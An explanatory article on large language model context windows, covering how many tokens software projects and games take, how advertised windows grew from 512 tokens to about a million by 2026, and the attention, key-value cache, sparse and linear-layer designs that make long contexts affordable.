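# Context windows in large language models and the generation of whole software projects and games

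## Tokens, context windows and the size of a software project

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it one small piece, or token, at a time. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at once, which has grown from about a thousand tokens in 2019 to about a million in 2026. This growth matters to programmers because programs are text. A small window could hold one file of a program, so the model had to guess at the rest, but a large window can often hold every file. Many people came to expect that a model with a large window could write a whole program or game from a description.

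### Tokens and windows

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Before a model receives a text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are one token each, while unusual strings are split into several. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, reports that "Hello World" is 2 tokens, while the shorter string "_0x50e6" is 6. Tokenizers differ from model to model, so the same file can have different token counts. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared ten tokenizers on text from eight domains and found enough variation to reject the common rule that a token is three-quarters of a word. Any token count for a program is therefore approximate unless the tokenizer is specified.

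Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory", as distinct from the large body of text that a model learned from in training. The window has to hold the user's question, the standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and images, the descriptions of the model's tools and the results those tools return. It also has to hold the model's answer and the reasoning it writes out before answering. A request fails with an error if the input alone is longer than the window, and an answer that reaches the window's limit is cut off there.

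The output limit is the maximum number of tokens a model can write per request, and it is separate from the context window and much smaller. Claude Fable 5 has a context window of a million tokens and an output limit of 128,000, and its reasoning counts against both.

### From one line to a whole repository

A repository is the complete set of files that make up a software project, including source code, tests, documentation and configuration. The smallest job a model can do in a repository is to finish a line. In *CrossCodeEval* (2023), a code-completion benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), the model is given on average 70 to 120 lines of a file and has to supply the next one or two, which is 12 to 17 tokens. Fixing a bug is harder because the model must first find the fault, but the change itself is usually small. *Stratum* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined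 752 bug fixes in three well-known Python projects and found that the median fix edits two files. In both jobs, the model works on a program that people have already designed.

Whole-project generation means producing a complete, runnable program or game from a specification, which is a written description of what the program must do, without any human-written code. The model starts with an empty folder and has to choose the data structures, divide the program into files, decide how the parts will exchange information, and then write every part to fit those choices.

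Specifications are short compared with the programs they describe. In *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 186 tasks, they have a median length of about 16,900 characters, or some 4,000 tokens. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where the task is to write a Python library, they average 18,800 tokens. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code. The model can run the program any number of times and has to work out much of the specification by experimenting with it.

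Models seldom do this work in a single answer. Usually the model works as an agent, running in a loop with tools that let it create files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and controls what enters the context window. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose a bare harness, in which the model issues a terminal command at each turn and gets the output back. Both the command and the output take up room in the window.

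A chess program that draws a handsome board and lets the viewer move a pawn makes a good demo, but it may still allow illegal castling or crash when somebody saves a game. Benchmarks look for such faults with hidden tests, which are automatic checks of a program's behaviour that the model cannot see while it works. Ding and colleagues copy the finished project into a clean environment, install it with a script the model wrote, and then run the tests, a median of 38 per project. Their score, pass@1, is the share of tasks for which a model's single attempt passes every test. Yang and colleagues use a median of 770 tests per program.

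### How many tokens a project takes

Programmers measure projects in lines of code, and a line is roughly ten tokens. *CrossCodeEval* reports both lines and tokens for its excerpts, which work out to 10.4 tokens per line for Python, 9.3 for Java, 8.2 for C# and 8.1 for TypeScript. The longer excerpts in *R2C2-Coder* (2024), another code completion benchmark, work out to between 9.2 and 10.8 in the same four languages.

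A much larger body of code allows a rougher check. Savenkov (2026), in *CIDR*, describes 4,687 company repositories with 45.4 billion characters on 1.03 billion lines, or 44 characters per line. Sehgal and colleagues measured 4.17 bytes per token across six open-source projects. A byte is one character in ordinary code, so the company code, at that rate, would average about 10.5 tokens per line.

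Savenkov's total includes blank lines and comments. Many published sizes leave them out, but a model still loads the comments, so ten tokens per line will understate those projects' token counts. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) equated a million tokens with "over 75,000 lines of code", or about 13 tokens per line. The higher figure may reflect a line count that excludes blank lines and comments, or only caution.

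The table below uses ten throughout. Its sizes for SQLite (a database engine that runs inside other programs), PHP (the interpreter for a language common on web servers) and FFmpeg (a converter for audio and video) come from ProgramBench, where Yang and colleagues counted each project's own lines and left out bundled libraries and generated code. SQLite appears twice because its developers publish their own count. FastAPI, a toolkit for web services, and OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, come from *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark on large existing systems. The small game's size of 5,000 lines is an assumption that seems reasonable for a puzzle or arcade game by one person.

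| Project | Lines of code | Tokens at ten per line | Fits in a million-token window? | Whose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small game | 5,000 | 50,000 | Yes | Assumed |
| Median E2E-SWE project | 7,360 | 74,000 | Yes | Ding and colleagues |
| FastAPI | 52,500 | 525,000 | Yes | *LoLBench* |
| SQLite | 75,000 | 750,000 | Yes | Yang and colleagues |
| SQLite | 155,800 | 1.56 million | No | SQLite |
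| PHP | 278,000 | 2.78 million | No | Yang and colleagues |
| FFmpeg | 486,000 | 4.86 million | No | Yang and colleagues |
| OpenJDK | 7.7 million | 77 million | No | *LoLBench* |

The two SQLite rows disagree by a factor of two, probably because Yang and colleagues took their figure from a test-coverage tool, and such tools normally count only executable lines. Counting bytes avoids this problem. SQLite also comes as a single source file, which at the end of 2021 held 238,000 lines, including comments and blanks, in 8.4 megabytes. At 4.17 bytes per token, that is about two million tokens, so pasting the file into a million-token window would produce an error. PHP and FFmpeg are far too large by any count. When Yang and colleagues included every code file in the two repositories, they got 1.97 million and 1.8 million lines, or nearly 20 million tokens each.

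A project's size also depends on what is counted as part of it. SQLite's developers keep 590 times as much test code as library code. The tests run to some 92 million lines, which at ten tokens per line would fill a million-token window more than 900 times. Sehgal and colleagues counted tokens directly in whole repositories, including documentation and configuration. Two Python libraries, requests (150,000 tokens) and Flask (270,000), would fit in that window. The core of Vue, a toolkit for web pages, came to 1.5 million tokens, and Django, a much larger toolkit for building websites, to 6.2 million. In a trial on two repositories, *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints* (2026) found that most of the text was data files, and that filtering removed 96% of the tokens and left only source code.

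Famous projects are a poor guide to the size of ordinary ones, though. *Putting It All into Context* (2025) cites a survey in which fewer than 2% of the repositories on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, had more than 100,000 lines, the most that fits in a million tokens. A random sample of 50 Python projects in *De-Hallucinator* (2024) averaged 488,635 tokens each, nearly four times what GPT-4 could hold at the time and about half of a million-token window. Company code can be larger. The repositories in Savenkov's collection average about 220,000 lines, or 2.2 million tokens, although a few very large repositories can raise such an average, and other programs generated about 18% of the lines.

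These figures all leave out a large part of the work of making a game, because they don't count pictures, three-dimensional models, animations, music or sound effects. Even the command-line programs in ProgramBench raised a small version of this problem, because some of the tests need images or audio files. Yang and colleagues gave the models those files because the models might not be able to make them.

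### The argument in five premises

The expectation that larger context windows would help with code generation predates the million-token window. In March 2023, when the longest version of GPT-4 could take in 32,000 tokens, a programmer posting as mathemagic1an (2023) called that "a massive unlock for codegen" and noted that over a third of tRPC, a popular project with about 82,000 tokens of TypeScript, would fit. Anthropic's 2025 announcement said developers could include entire codebases in a single request. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* went a little further, saying that developers could load the codebase and "use it directly".

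None of these statements promises that a model will write a whole project. People add that part themselves, and getting there takes more steps than it seems to. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The project fits in the window.
2. The model uses all that the window holds.
3. Not seeing the whole project was what held models back.
4. The model can write as much as a project needs.
5. What it writes works as a whole.

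Therefore a model with a large enough window can produce a complete program or game from a description.

Working out whether an existing project fits in the context window is nearly simple arithmetic. It is harder for a project that does not exist yet, because the window fills up as the agent works. At the start it holds little more than a specification of a few thousand tokens. By the end it may have to hold the finished code, earlier drafts of that code, the model's reasoning, and the output of every command. In a window of one million tokens, a finished project of 750,000 tokens leaves a quarter of the space for everything else.

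A file can fit well within the advertised context limit and still have no effect on the answer, because the model may not use everything in its context. Anthropic says in its own announcement that the value of a million tokens depends on whether the model can recall the right details and reason across them.

The third premise, which people rarely state, is that when a model with a small window broke a program, it did so because the relevant file was outside the window. Sehgal and colleagues see the same assumption in the industry, whose answer to repositories too large for an agent's context window "has been capacity". They argue instead that agents have trouble finding the right files and forget what they learned in earlier sessions. Another possibility is that models are not good enough at design. Experiments can separate these explanations by comparing how the same model performs with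 the whole codebase and with only the few files relevant to the task.

The output limit restricts how much code a model can write in one answer. At ten tokens per line, a limit of 128,000 tokens allows 12,800 lines, minus whatever the model uses for reasoning. The median E2E-SWE project would fit into one answer. A project the size of FastAPI would need at least five, and the model would have to keep the later answers consistent with the earlier ones.

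The last premise is also mostly about consistency. Fifty files can each look correct on their own and still fail together because two of them use different date formats. Ding and colleagues give no partial credit because one missing behaviour can likewise make a program useless, even if most of its tests pass.

The conclusion needs all five premises, but the consequences differ depending on which one is false. If a project does not fit in the context window, or the model cannot write enough of it, the model has to work on it in parts, and the argument no longer applies. If the premise about causes is false, models might still learn to write whole projects, perhaps during the same years in which their windows grew, but the larger windows would not be the reason.

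## How advertised context windows grew from 2018 to 2026

The argument's first premise, that the project fits in the window, depends on the window size that model makers advertise. The advertised size grew about a thousandfold between 2019 and 2024. Since then, the leading makers have settled near one million tokens, two of them after advertising larger windows.

### From 512 tokens to a million

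OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had a context window of 512 tokens, or about 50 lines of code. The window doubled with each of the next three versions, to 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019, 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 4,096 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, according to Rickard's *The Context Length Observation*. Even GPT-3.5 could take in only about 400 lines at a time, fewer than many single source files contain.

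Growth sped up in 2023. GPT-4 came in versions of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Anthropic's Claude 2 followed in July with 100,000, enough for the median E2E-SWE project, and Claude 2.1 doubled that to 200,000 in November. These sizes and dates come from the research group Epoch AI, which compiled the context windows of 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025.

Google made the biggest single jump in February 2024 with Gemini 1.5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, recorded that it accepted 128,000 tokens in general release, a million in a limited preview, and ten million in research tests. Gemini 1.0 had accepted 30,720 tokens, so the preview's window was 34 times as large. Willison also quotes Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's document assistant NotebookLM, as saying that his team could fit about 1,500 words in the window when they began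 in the summer of 2022 and 1.5 million by November 2024.

Two companies advertised even larger windows. In August 2024 Magic, a start-up building models for programmers, announced LTM-2-mini with a window of 100 million tokens, more than enough to hold all of OpenJDK. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout, which anyone can download, and claimed a window of 10 million tokens for it.

| Date | Model | Window in tokens | Lines of code at ten tokens each | Source |
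|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 | 50 | Rickard |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 | 100 | Rickard |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | 200 | Rickard |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 | 400 | Rickard |
| 2023 | GPT-4, two versions | 8,000 and 32,000 | 800 and 3,200 | Epoch AI |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 | 10,000 | Epoch AI |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 20,000 | Epoch AI |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5, limited preview | 1 million | 100,000 | Willison |
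| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5, research tests | 10 million | 1 million | Willison |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 200,000 | Epoch AI |
| August 2024 | LTM-2-mini, announcement | 100 million | 10 million | Magic |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 1 million | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 | 105,000 | Willison |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, public test | 1 million | 100,000 | Willison |
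| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, general release | 1 million | 100,000 | Willison |

Million-token context windows took about two years to go from a preview to something most paying developers could expect. Anthropic said in March 2024 that all three of its Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it launched them with 200,000. In August 2025 it opened a million-token window to the public, starting with customers who had bought at least $400 of credit. It lifted the remaining restrictions in March 2026.

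OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a context window of a million tokens in April 2025, but the later GPT-5.2 had 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. GPT-5.4 returned to a million in early 2026. AI Central's *The million token models* describes early 2026 as the end of a race, with five leading models reaching a million tokens in a single quarter. Its dates are wrong, since one of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, came out in April 2025, but it is right that a million tokens no longer set a model apart by early 2026.

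### The growth rate before and after 2024

Advertised context windows grew by a factor of 1,024 in five years, from 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 to 1,048,576 for Gemini 1.5 in 2024. That averages to a fourfold increase each year, but most of the growth came late. GPT-3.5, released three years after GPT-2, had a window only four times as large, and the remaining factor of 256 took about two years.

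The same calculation for 2024 to 2026 gives a factor of one. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for the three Gemini 4 models of November 2026, exactly the same as the 2024 figure. Measured from the two million tokens of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's window has halved.

People who extrapolated from the years of fastest growth overestimated what would follow. Rickard proposed a counterpart to Moore's law for computer chips, in which the longest context window would double about every two years. That was cautious, since Rickard's own figures show the window roughly tripling every year, from 512 tokens to GPT-4's eventual 128,000 in five years. Even so, growth after 2024 was slower than Rickard's rule predicted.

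Epoch AI measured a much higher rate, thirtyfold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of tenfold to fiftyfold. The group took every model whose window was among the ten longest on the day of its release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date. The data held so few models in July 2023 that Llama 2, with a window of 4,000 tokens, counted as one of the ten, which lowers the early end of the line and makes it steeper. By February 2025 ten models had a million tokens or more, nine of them versions of Gemini. From then until the data end in June 2025, only Llama 4 Scout joined the list. The data behind the thirtyfold figure therefore already showed the plateau, and much of the slope comes from the climb of 2023 and early 2024.

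The trend also overpredicted later growth. Even at tenfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, windows would have grown from a million tokens in June 2025 to about 26 million by November 2026.

### Windows at the end of 2026

The makers' context windows have converged, with some growing and others shrinking. The table compares the longest window each maker offered in Epoch AI's data, up to June 2025, with that of a recent model. Its figures for Claude and GPT come from the companies' own specification pages, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

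| Maker | Longest window by June 2025 | Recent model | Its window | Source for the recent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 130,000 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | up to 1 million | Google Cloud |
| Anthropic | 200,000 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 million | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 1 million | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |
| Google | 2 million | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | 1,048,576 | Google Cloud |
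| Meta | 10 million | Muse Wonder and Muse Ember | 1 million | Google Cloud |

Small, cheap models now have context windows of the same size. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists a window of up to a million tokens for that model, and Anthropic's smallest current model, Haiku 5.5, has a million-token window in the company's apps. Anthropic no longer treats window size as a selling point for its newest large model, whose product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices and about sixteen benchmark results but no window size.

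The figures in the table are similar but not directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input because OpenAI reserves the other 128,000 for output. Google applies one limit to input and output combined, so a developer who sends Gemini 4 a million tokens of code leaves fewer than 49,000 for reasoning and an answer.

Tokens also hold less text than they used to, at least at Anthropic, which changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7. A million tokens used to hold about 750,000 words and now hold about 555,000. Anthropic gives no separate figure for code. If the change affects code as much as prose, a line that took ten tokens now takes about 13.5, and a million-token window holds about 74,000 lines instead of 100,000. SQLite, which Yang and colleagues counted at 75,000 lines, would then be slightly too large to fit.

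Finally, the window that a customer gets depends on where the customer uses the model. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all have a million tokens for developers who send requests to Anthropic's servers from their own programs. In Anthropic's own apps the same three models have 500,000, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

People who run a model on their own computer can end up with a much smaller context window than the advertised one. In January 2025 Willison tried a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that could take a million tokens. He gave it all the Python code of one of his projects, about 63,000 tokens, and asked for a detailed description. The answer seemed to cover only the last file. Ollama, the program he was using to run the model, had a default limit of 2,048 tokens and had dropped the rest of the input.

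### Why the growth stopped near a million

One explanation is that attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to all the tokens before it, requires computation that grows faster than the input. Logan Kilpatrick, who works with developers at Google DeepMind, said in AI Engineer's *A year of Gemini progress + what comes next* (2025) that "the current model paradigm doesn't work for infinite context" and that new inventions would be necessary. The newsletter Understanding AI also predicts that language models will run into fundamental limits of attention relatively soon.

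This is a good reason to doubt that windows can grow forever, but it doesn't explain why they stopped at a million tokens, since Google had promising results at ten million in February 2024. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that Google DeepMind didn't release the ten-million version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it cost too much to run. Anthropic says it also had models that could read more than a million tokens some 17 months before it sold that ability to the public.

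Long context windows are demanding partly because they need a lot of memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token in the window, in what is called the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. The smaller of the two Qwen models with million-token windows has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, which occupy about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Running it on a million tokens takes at least 120 gigabytes, so most of the memory goes to handling the input.

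Latent Space's *Context Drought*, a newsletter issue from March 2026, blames stalled context window growth on a worldwide shortage of memory chips, especially the fast kind that sits next to AI processors. In the podcast conversation it quotes, the host and a guest, Doug O'Laughlin, imagine "context rationing", with tiny windows for free users and a million tokens as a luxury. The shortage may well be keeping windows from growing now, but it can't be the only cause, because Google had already declined to release a ten-million-token window for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model.

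Demand may have been weak too. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, wrote in January 2025 that very large windows were not useful for coding, because every model seemed to get confused beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Models have improved much since, but Anthropic still warns in its documentation that more context isn't automatically better. For long sessions it recommends compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of a session with a summary. Zhang (2026) argues in *The Ultra-Long Context Paradox* for windows above a million tokens, but grants that the field has mostly worked within smaller ones. Developers summarise, fetch only the passages they need, or divide the work among several agents, each with its own window.

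These explanations overlap, since attention requires the memory, and customers will pay for the memory only if the model uses the input well. Still, the companies' choices suggest that economics mattered more than a technical limit, because Google and OpenAI both moved to smaller windows after they had already built larger ones. Google had sold a window of two million tokens and went back to one million. OpenAI went from one million to 400,000 and back within about a year.

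### Forecasts of much larger windows

When Magic announced a context window of 100 million tokens, it also argued that a model would write much better code if it had all of a user's code, documentation and libraries in its context, including private material that it could not have learned in training. This takes the expectation behind the five premises to its limit, since almost any project fits in 100 million tokens. The model did not soon become an ordinary product that developers could compare with others, and ten months after the announcement, Epoch AI's table of 123 models included none from Magic.

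Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast in 2024 that context windows would become practically unlimited. He spoke after their steepest rise on record. In 2026, the leading developers offer windows of roughly the size Google was previewing at the time of his forecast.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a town hall that context windows would become 100 times longer. Latent Space, which reported the remark, gave no date by which he expected this, so no one can yet show that he was wrong. A hundredfold increase from one million tokens would be 100 million, the size that Magic had announced. After that report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a window of 1.05 million tokens.

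Epoch AI's essay also considers windows of ten billion tokens, which could let a model learn a job by keeping its whole work history in view. If an agent records its screen twice a second at 250 tokens per image, a million tokens last about half an hour, ten million last about six hours, and ten billion last about eight months. Text is much more compact, and the essay estimates that 40 million tokens of reading and spoken thought might hold several months of work. The essay said windows of this kind could arrive "very soon" if growth continued at even a fraction of thirtyfold a year, but the largest window among the five makers in the table above has not grown since.

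Latent Space forecast the opposite in March 2026, saying windows would not grow meaningfully beyond a million tokens in the next two years. On the podcast, its host spoke of five or ten years. The two-year forecast has held for nine months. If it holds for the full period, PHP will still not fit in a typical window in early 2028.

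## What a long context costs and how it was made possible

A million-token window takes a lot of computation and memory, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the input's length and the key-value cache grows with every token. In 2023, the cache for a million tokens would have filled the memory of several of the best AI chips. By September 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model that needed about one gigabyte for a cache of that length.

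### How attention works

A language model is a stack of layers, often between 40 and 100 of them, and every token passes through the stack as a vector, or list of numbers. In each layer, attention computes three new vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what earlier text would be relevant to the token, the key describes what kind of text the token itself is, and the value holds the information to pass on. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical walkthrough from the developers of a program for running models, gives the steps for each new token:

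1. Score every token so far, by multiplying the new token's query with that token's key: zᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d, where d is the length of the vectors.
2. Turn the scores into weights that add up to one: aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).
3. Add up the values, each multiplied by its weight: o = Σ aᵢvᵢ.

Suppose the model reaches a call to save_game, a function defined 900 lines earlier. If training went well, the tokens of the definition get high attention weights, and information about the function's arguments is added to the vector for the call. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in separate units called heads, which can pick up different relationships.

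The first token needs one attention score, the tenth needs ten, and an input of N tokens needs about N²/2 in total in every head of every layer. A thousand tokens need about half a million scores, and a million tokens need about 500 billion, which is a million times as many.

How much the computation for attention matters depends on how much other work the model does. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 query heads of 128 numbers each. It performs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, two for each parameter, however long the input is. Attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones, adds about 2.6 million operations for each earlier token. It matches the rest of the model's computation at about 53,000 tokens, and for the last token of a million-token prompt it would need almost 19 times as much.

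Users notice this as a wait before the first word of an answer. Willison relayed measurements by the engineer Awni Hannun, who ran the smaller of Alibaba's two Qwen models with million-token context windows on a powerful Mac. The model took 350 seconds to process a 120,000-token prompt, then generated 31 tokens per second.

### The size of the key-value cache

Each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The model can keep these in its key-value cache because they never change, since they depend only on the text that came before them. The size of the cache in bytes is:

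2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and it caches both a key and a value for every token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. At about four characters per token, that is about 80,000 bytes for each character of the program.

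Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory. One user's session would therefore occupy more than four H100s, in addition to the chips that hold the model. Many users can share one copy of the model's parameters, but each needs a separate cache unless their prompts begin with the same text.

The formula also explains why the larger of Alibaba's two Qwen models needs at least 320 gigabytes of memory for a million tokens, compared with 120 for the smaller one, although the larger model has only twice as many parameters. It has 48 layers and 8 key-value heads, while the smaller model has 28 and 4, so its cache is 3.4 times as large.

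### Positions beyond the training length

Before the size of a million-token cache became a concern, models had to handle positions they had not seen in training. The three steps of attention ignore word order, so shuffling the earlier tokens would leave the weighted sum unchanged. Without information about order, a model could not distinguish "a - b" from "b - a" in code, because both contain the same tokens.

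Most models of the past few years have encoded token order with rotary position embeddings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. The method groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model multiplies a query at position m with a key at position n, the effect of the rotations depends only on the distance m − n. The pairs rotate at different speeds. With a head size of 128 and the original settings, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle.

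During training on 4,096 tokens, that slowest pair covers less than a tenth of its circle. At 32,768 tokens it reaches angles that never occurred in training, and the model's output soon becomes incoherent. In 2023 researchers at Meta proposed position interpolation, which divides every position by the extension factor, here eight, so that token 32,768 gets the angles that token 4,096 had before. About a thousand steps of further training were enough to adapt a model.

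Interpolation makes the order of neighbouring tokens harder to tell, because they now differ by only an eighth of the usual angle. YaRN, a method from later in 2023, leaves the fast pairs unchanged because they had already completed many rotations in training. It slows the slowest pairs by the full factor and the ones in between by less, and it slightly sharpens the attention weights.

Newer designs depend less on rotation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on two models with million-token windows, describes rotating only 64 of the 512 numbers in each vector. Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses no rotary embeddings. It represents the order of text through another kind of layer, in which the influence of older text gradually fades.

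### Memory traffic and cache size

A straightforward implementation of attention writes the whole table of scores to memory, one score for each pair of tokens, and reads it back to compute the weights. For 100,000 tokens, that table has ten billion entries, which take up 20 gigabytes per head at two bytes per entry. The chip then spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of memory.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids storing the full table of attention scores. It loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast memory on the chip, computes the scores for each block, adds their contribution to a running total and discards them. The result is the same as with ordinary attention, apart from rounding. The number of multiplications still grows with the square of the length, though, and the key-value cache is no smaller.

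Shrinking the cache required other methods. Llama 3 70B already uses one of them, sharing 8 sets of keys and values among its 64 query heads. If every query head had its own set, the cache for a million tokens would take 2.6 terabytes instead of 328 gigabytes. Latent compression saves more by storing one short vector per token in each layer, from which the model can derive the keys and values for all the heads. In Kimi K3, this vector takes 1.125 kilobytes, whereas SGLang calculates that separate keys and values for all 96 heads would take 48 kilobytes per token in each layer.

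*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on the company's later and more economical model, notes that savings of this sort multiply with others. A model can also merge several neighbouring tokens into one cache entry and share the same cache across several layers. DeepSeek did all of this and stored most of the cache at 4 bits per number instead of 16, after training the model to tolerate the rounding. The part of the cache that grows with the input shrank to 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in DeepSeek's first model. This implies about 389,000 bytes per token for that first model, close to the figure for Llama 3 70B.

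### Attending to fewer tokens

Shrinking the cache does little to reduce the number of comparisons. The simplest way to do that is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the few hundred or few thousand tokens just before it. The number of comparisons per token then stops growing once the window is full. Google DeepMind uses sliding windows in Gemma 4, a family of models small enough for phones, laptops and single servers. According to Google DeepMind, the largest model has 60 layers and a context window of 256,000 tokens, but many of its layers attend only to the previous 1,024 tokens, or about 100 lines of code.

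Local layers can pass information along in stages, because each token's representation already contains some information from the tokens before it. In principle, 20 layers with windows of 1,024 tokens could carry a fact across about 20,000 tokens, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* notes, citing earlier research, that the actual reach is much shorter. Gemma 4 therefore mixes its local layers with global ones that attend to the whole context, and the last layer is always global. The global layers use one vector as both key and value, which removes the factor of 2 from the cache formula.

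Sparse attention keeps the whole input available but reads only selected parts of it. V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4*, uses it in about half of its layers. These layers merge every 4 tokens into one cache entry. A small scoring mechanism, the indexer, compares the current token with all of those entries at low precision, and full attention then reads only the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. The remaining layers merge every 128 tokens, or about 13 lines of code, into one entry and read all of the entries. All layers also read the latest 128 tokens unmerged.

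With a million tokens in the window, a sparse layer picks its 1,024 entries from 250,000, equivalent to about 410 lines of code out of 100,000. The choice differs between tokens and between layers, so the model can reach any line that the indexer ranks highly enough. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per written token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. V3.2 already used sparse attention, and the cache saving over an ordinary model is larger. The report puts V4-Pro's cache at about 2% of what a common layout with 8 key-value heads would take. With V4-Pro's 61 layers, that layout would take 250 gigabytes per million tokens, and 2% of that is 5 gigabytes.

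The indexer still has to go through every entry for every token, so the computation keeps a quadratic term, though a much smaller one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduces this term further. In the upper half of the network, one layer scores the whole input and passes on a pool of, for example, 16,384 promising positions, and later layers search only that pool. Writing a token after a million tokens of input then takes only a quarter more computation than after 4,000. This figure counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, which makes the increase look smaller because the search runs at 4 bits, but the computation per token still grows very little with input length.

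The same model also needs less computation to process a prompt token than to generate a new one, using 8 billion parameters for the former and 16 billion for the latter. Most prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 of its 40 layers, because the upper layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the twentieth. This suits coding agents, which process far more tokens than they generate.

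### Linear layers and their limits

A linear attention layer keeps one matrix of fixed size per head, S = Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ, and adds each new token to it, instead of storing a key and a value for every token in a growing cache. The model reads from the matrix by multiplying it by the current query. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) explains that storage therefore stays constant and computation grows only in proportion to the length. According to research cited in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), the gain in speed on current hardware begins at about 8,000 tokens.

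Everything the model has read has to share the one matrix. If a program sets a timeout to 60 in one file and changes it to 30 in another, simply adding the new value to the matrix leaves a blend of both. An improved rule, DeltaNet, first checks what the matrix already returns for a key and then writes only the correction. Kimi K3 also fades old information at a learned rate to make room for new. Neither removes the limit on how much the matrix can hold. A matrix for keys of 128 numbers can keep at most 128 associations fully separate, because that space has only 128 mutually perpendicular directions, and a codebase has many thousands of names.

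*Physics of Language Models* (2026) concludes that linear layers are good at recalling learned knowledge and handling very short contexts, but that a model needs attention to recall anything from more than a few hundred tokens back. According to the paper, even much longer training is unlikely to change this. The paper infers its advice for mixed models from the gap between attention and linear models, and only outlines the experiment that would test the advice directly. Still, the advice suits code, where a function name recalled inexactly produces an error.

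Most makers of large models have compromised by mixing linear layers with full-attention layers. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 with full attention, a ratio of roughly three to one. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) calls such mixing a common strategy, and its own design combines three compressed layers with one stronger layer. Some developers instead combine linear layers with sliding windows, which keeps memory use constant at any context length. If *Physics of Language Models* is right, those models will have trouble quoting distant text exactly.

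In Kimi K3, the linear layers use 54 megabytes of memory per session on each chip, regardless of the session's length. The full-attention layers use 27 kilobytes per token, so they need more memory than the linear layers after 2,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the full-attention layers use 27 gigabytes per chip, while a version of the model with only full-attention layers would use 105 gigabytes.

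| Model | How its layers attend to earlier text | Growing cache at a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, if stretched to a million tokens | 80 full-attention layers with shared key-value heads | 328 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 69 linear layers, 24 full-attention layers with latent compression | 27 GB on each chip |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 layers, alternating between sparse and heavily compressed attention | about 5 GB |
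| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38 sparse layers that share caches, 2 sliding-window layers | 0.9 GB |

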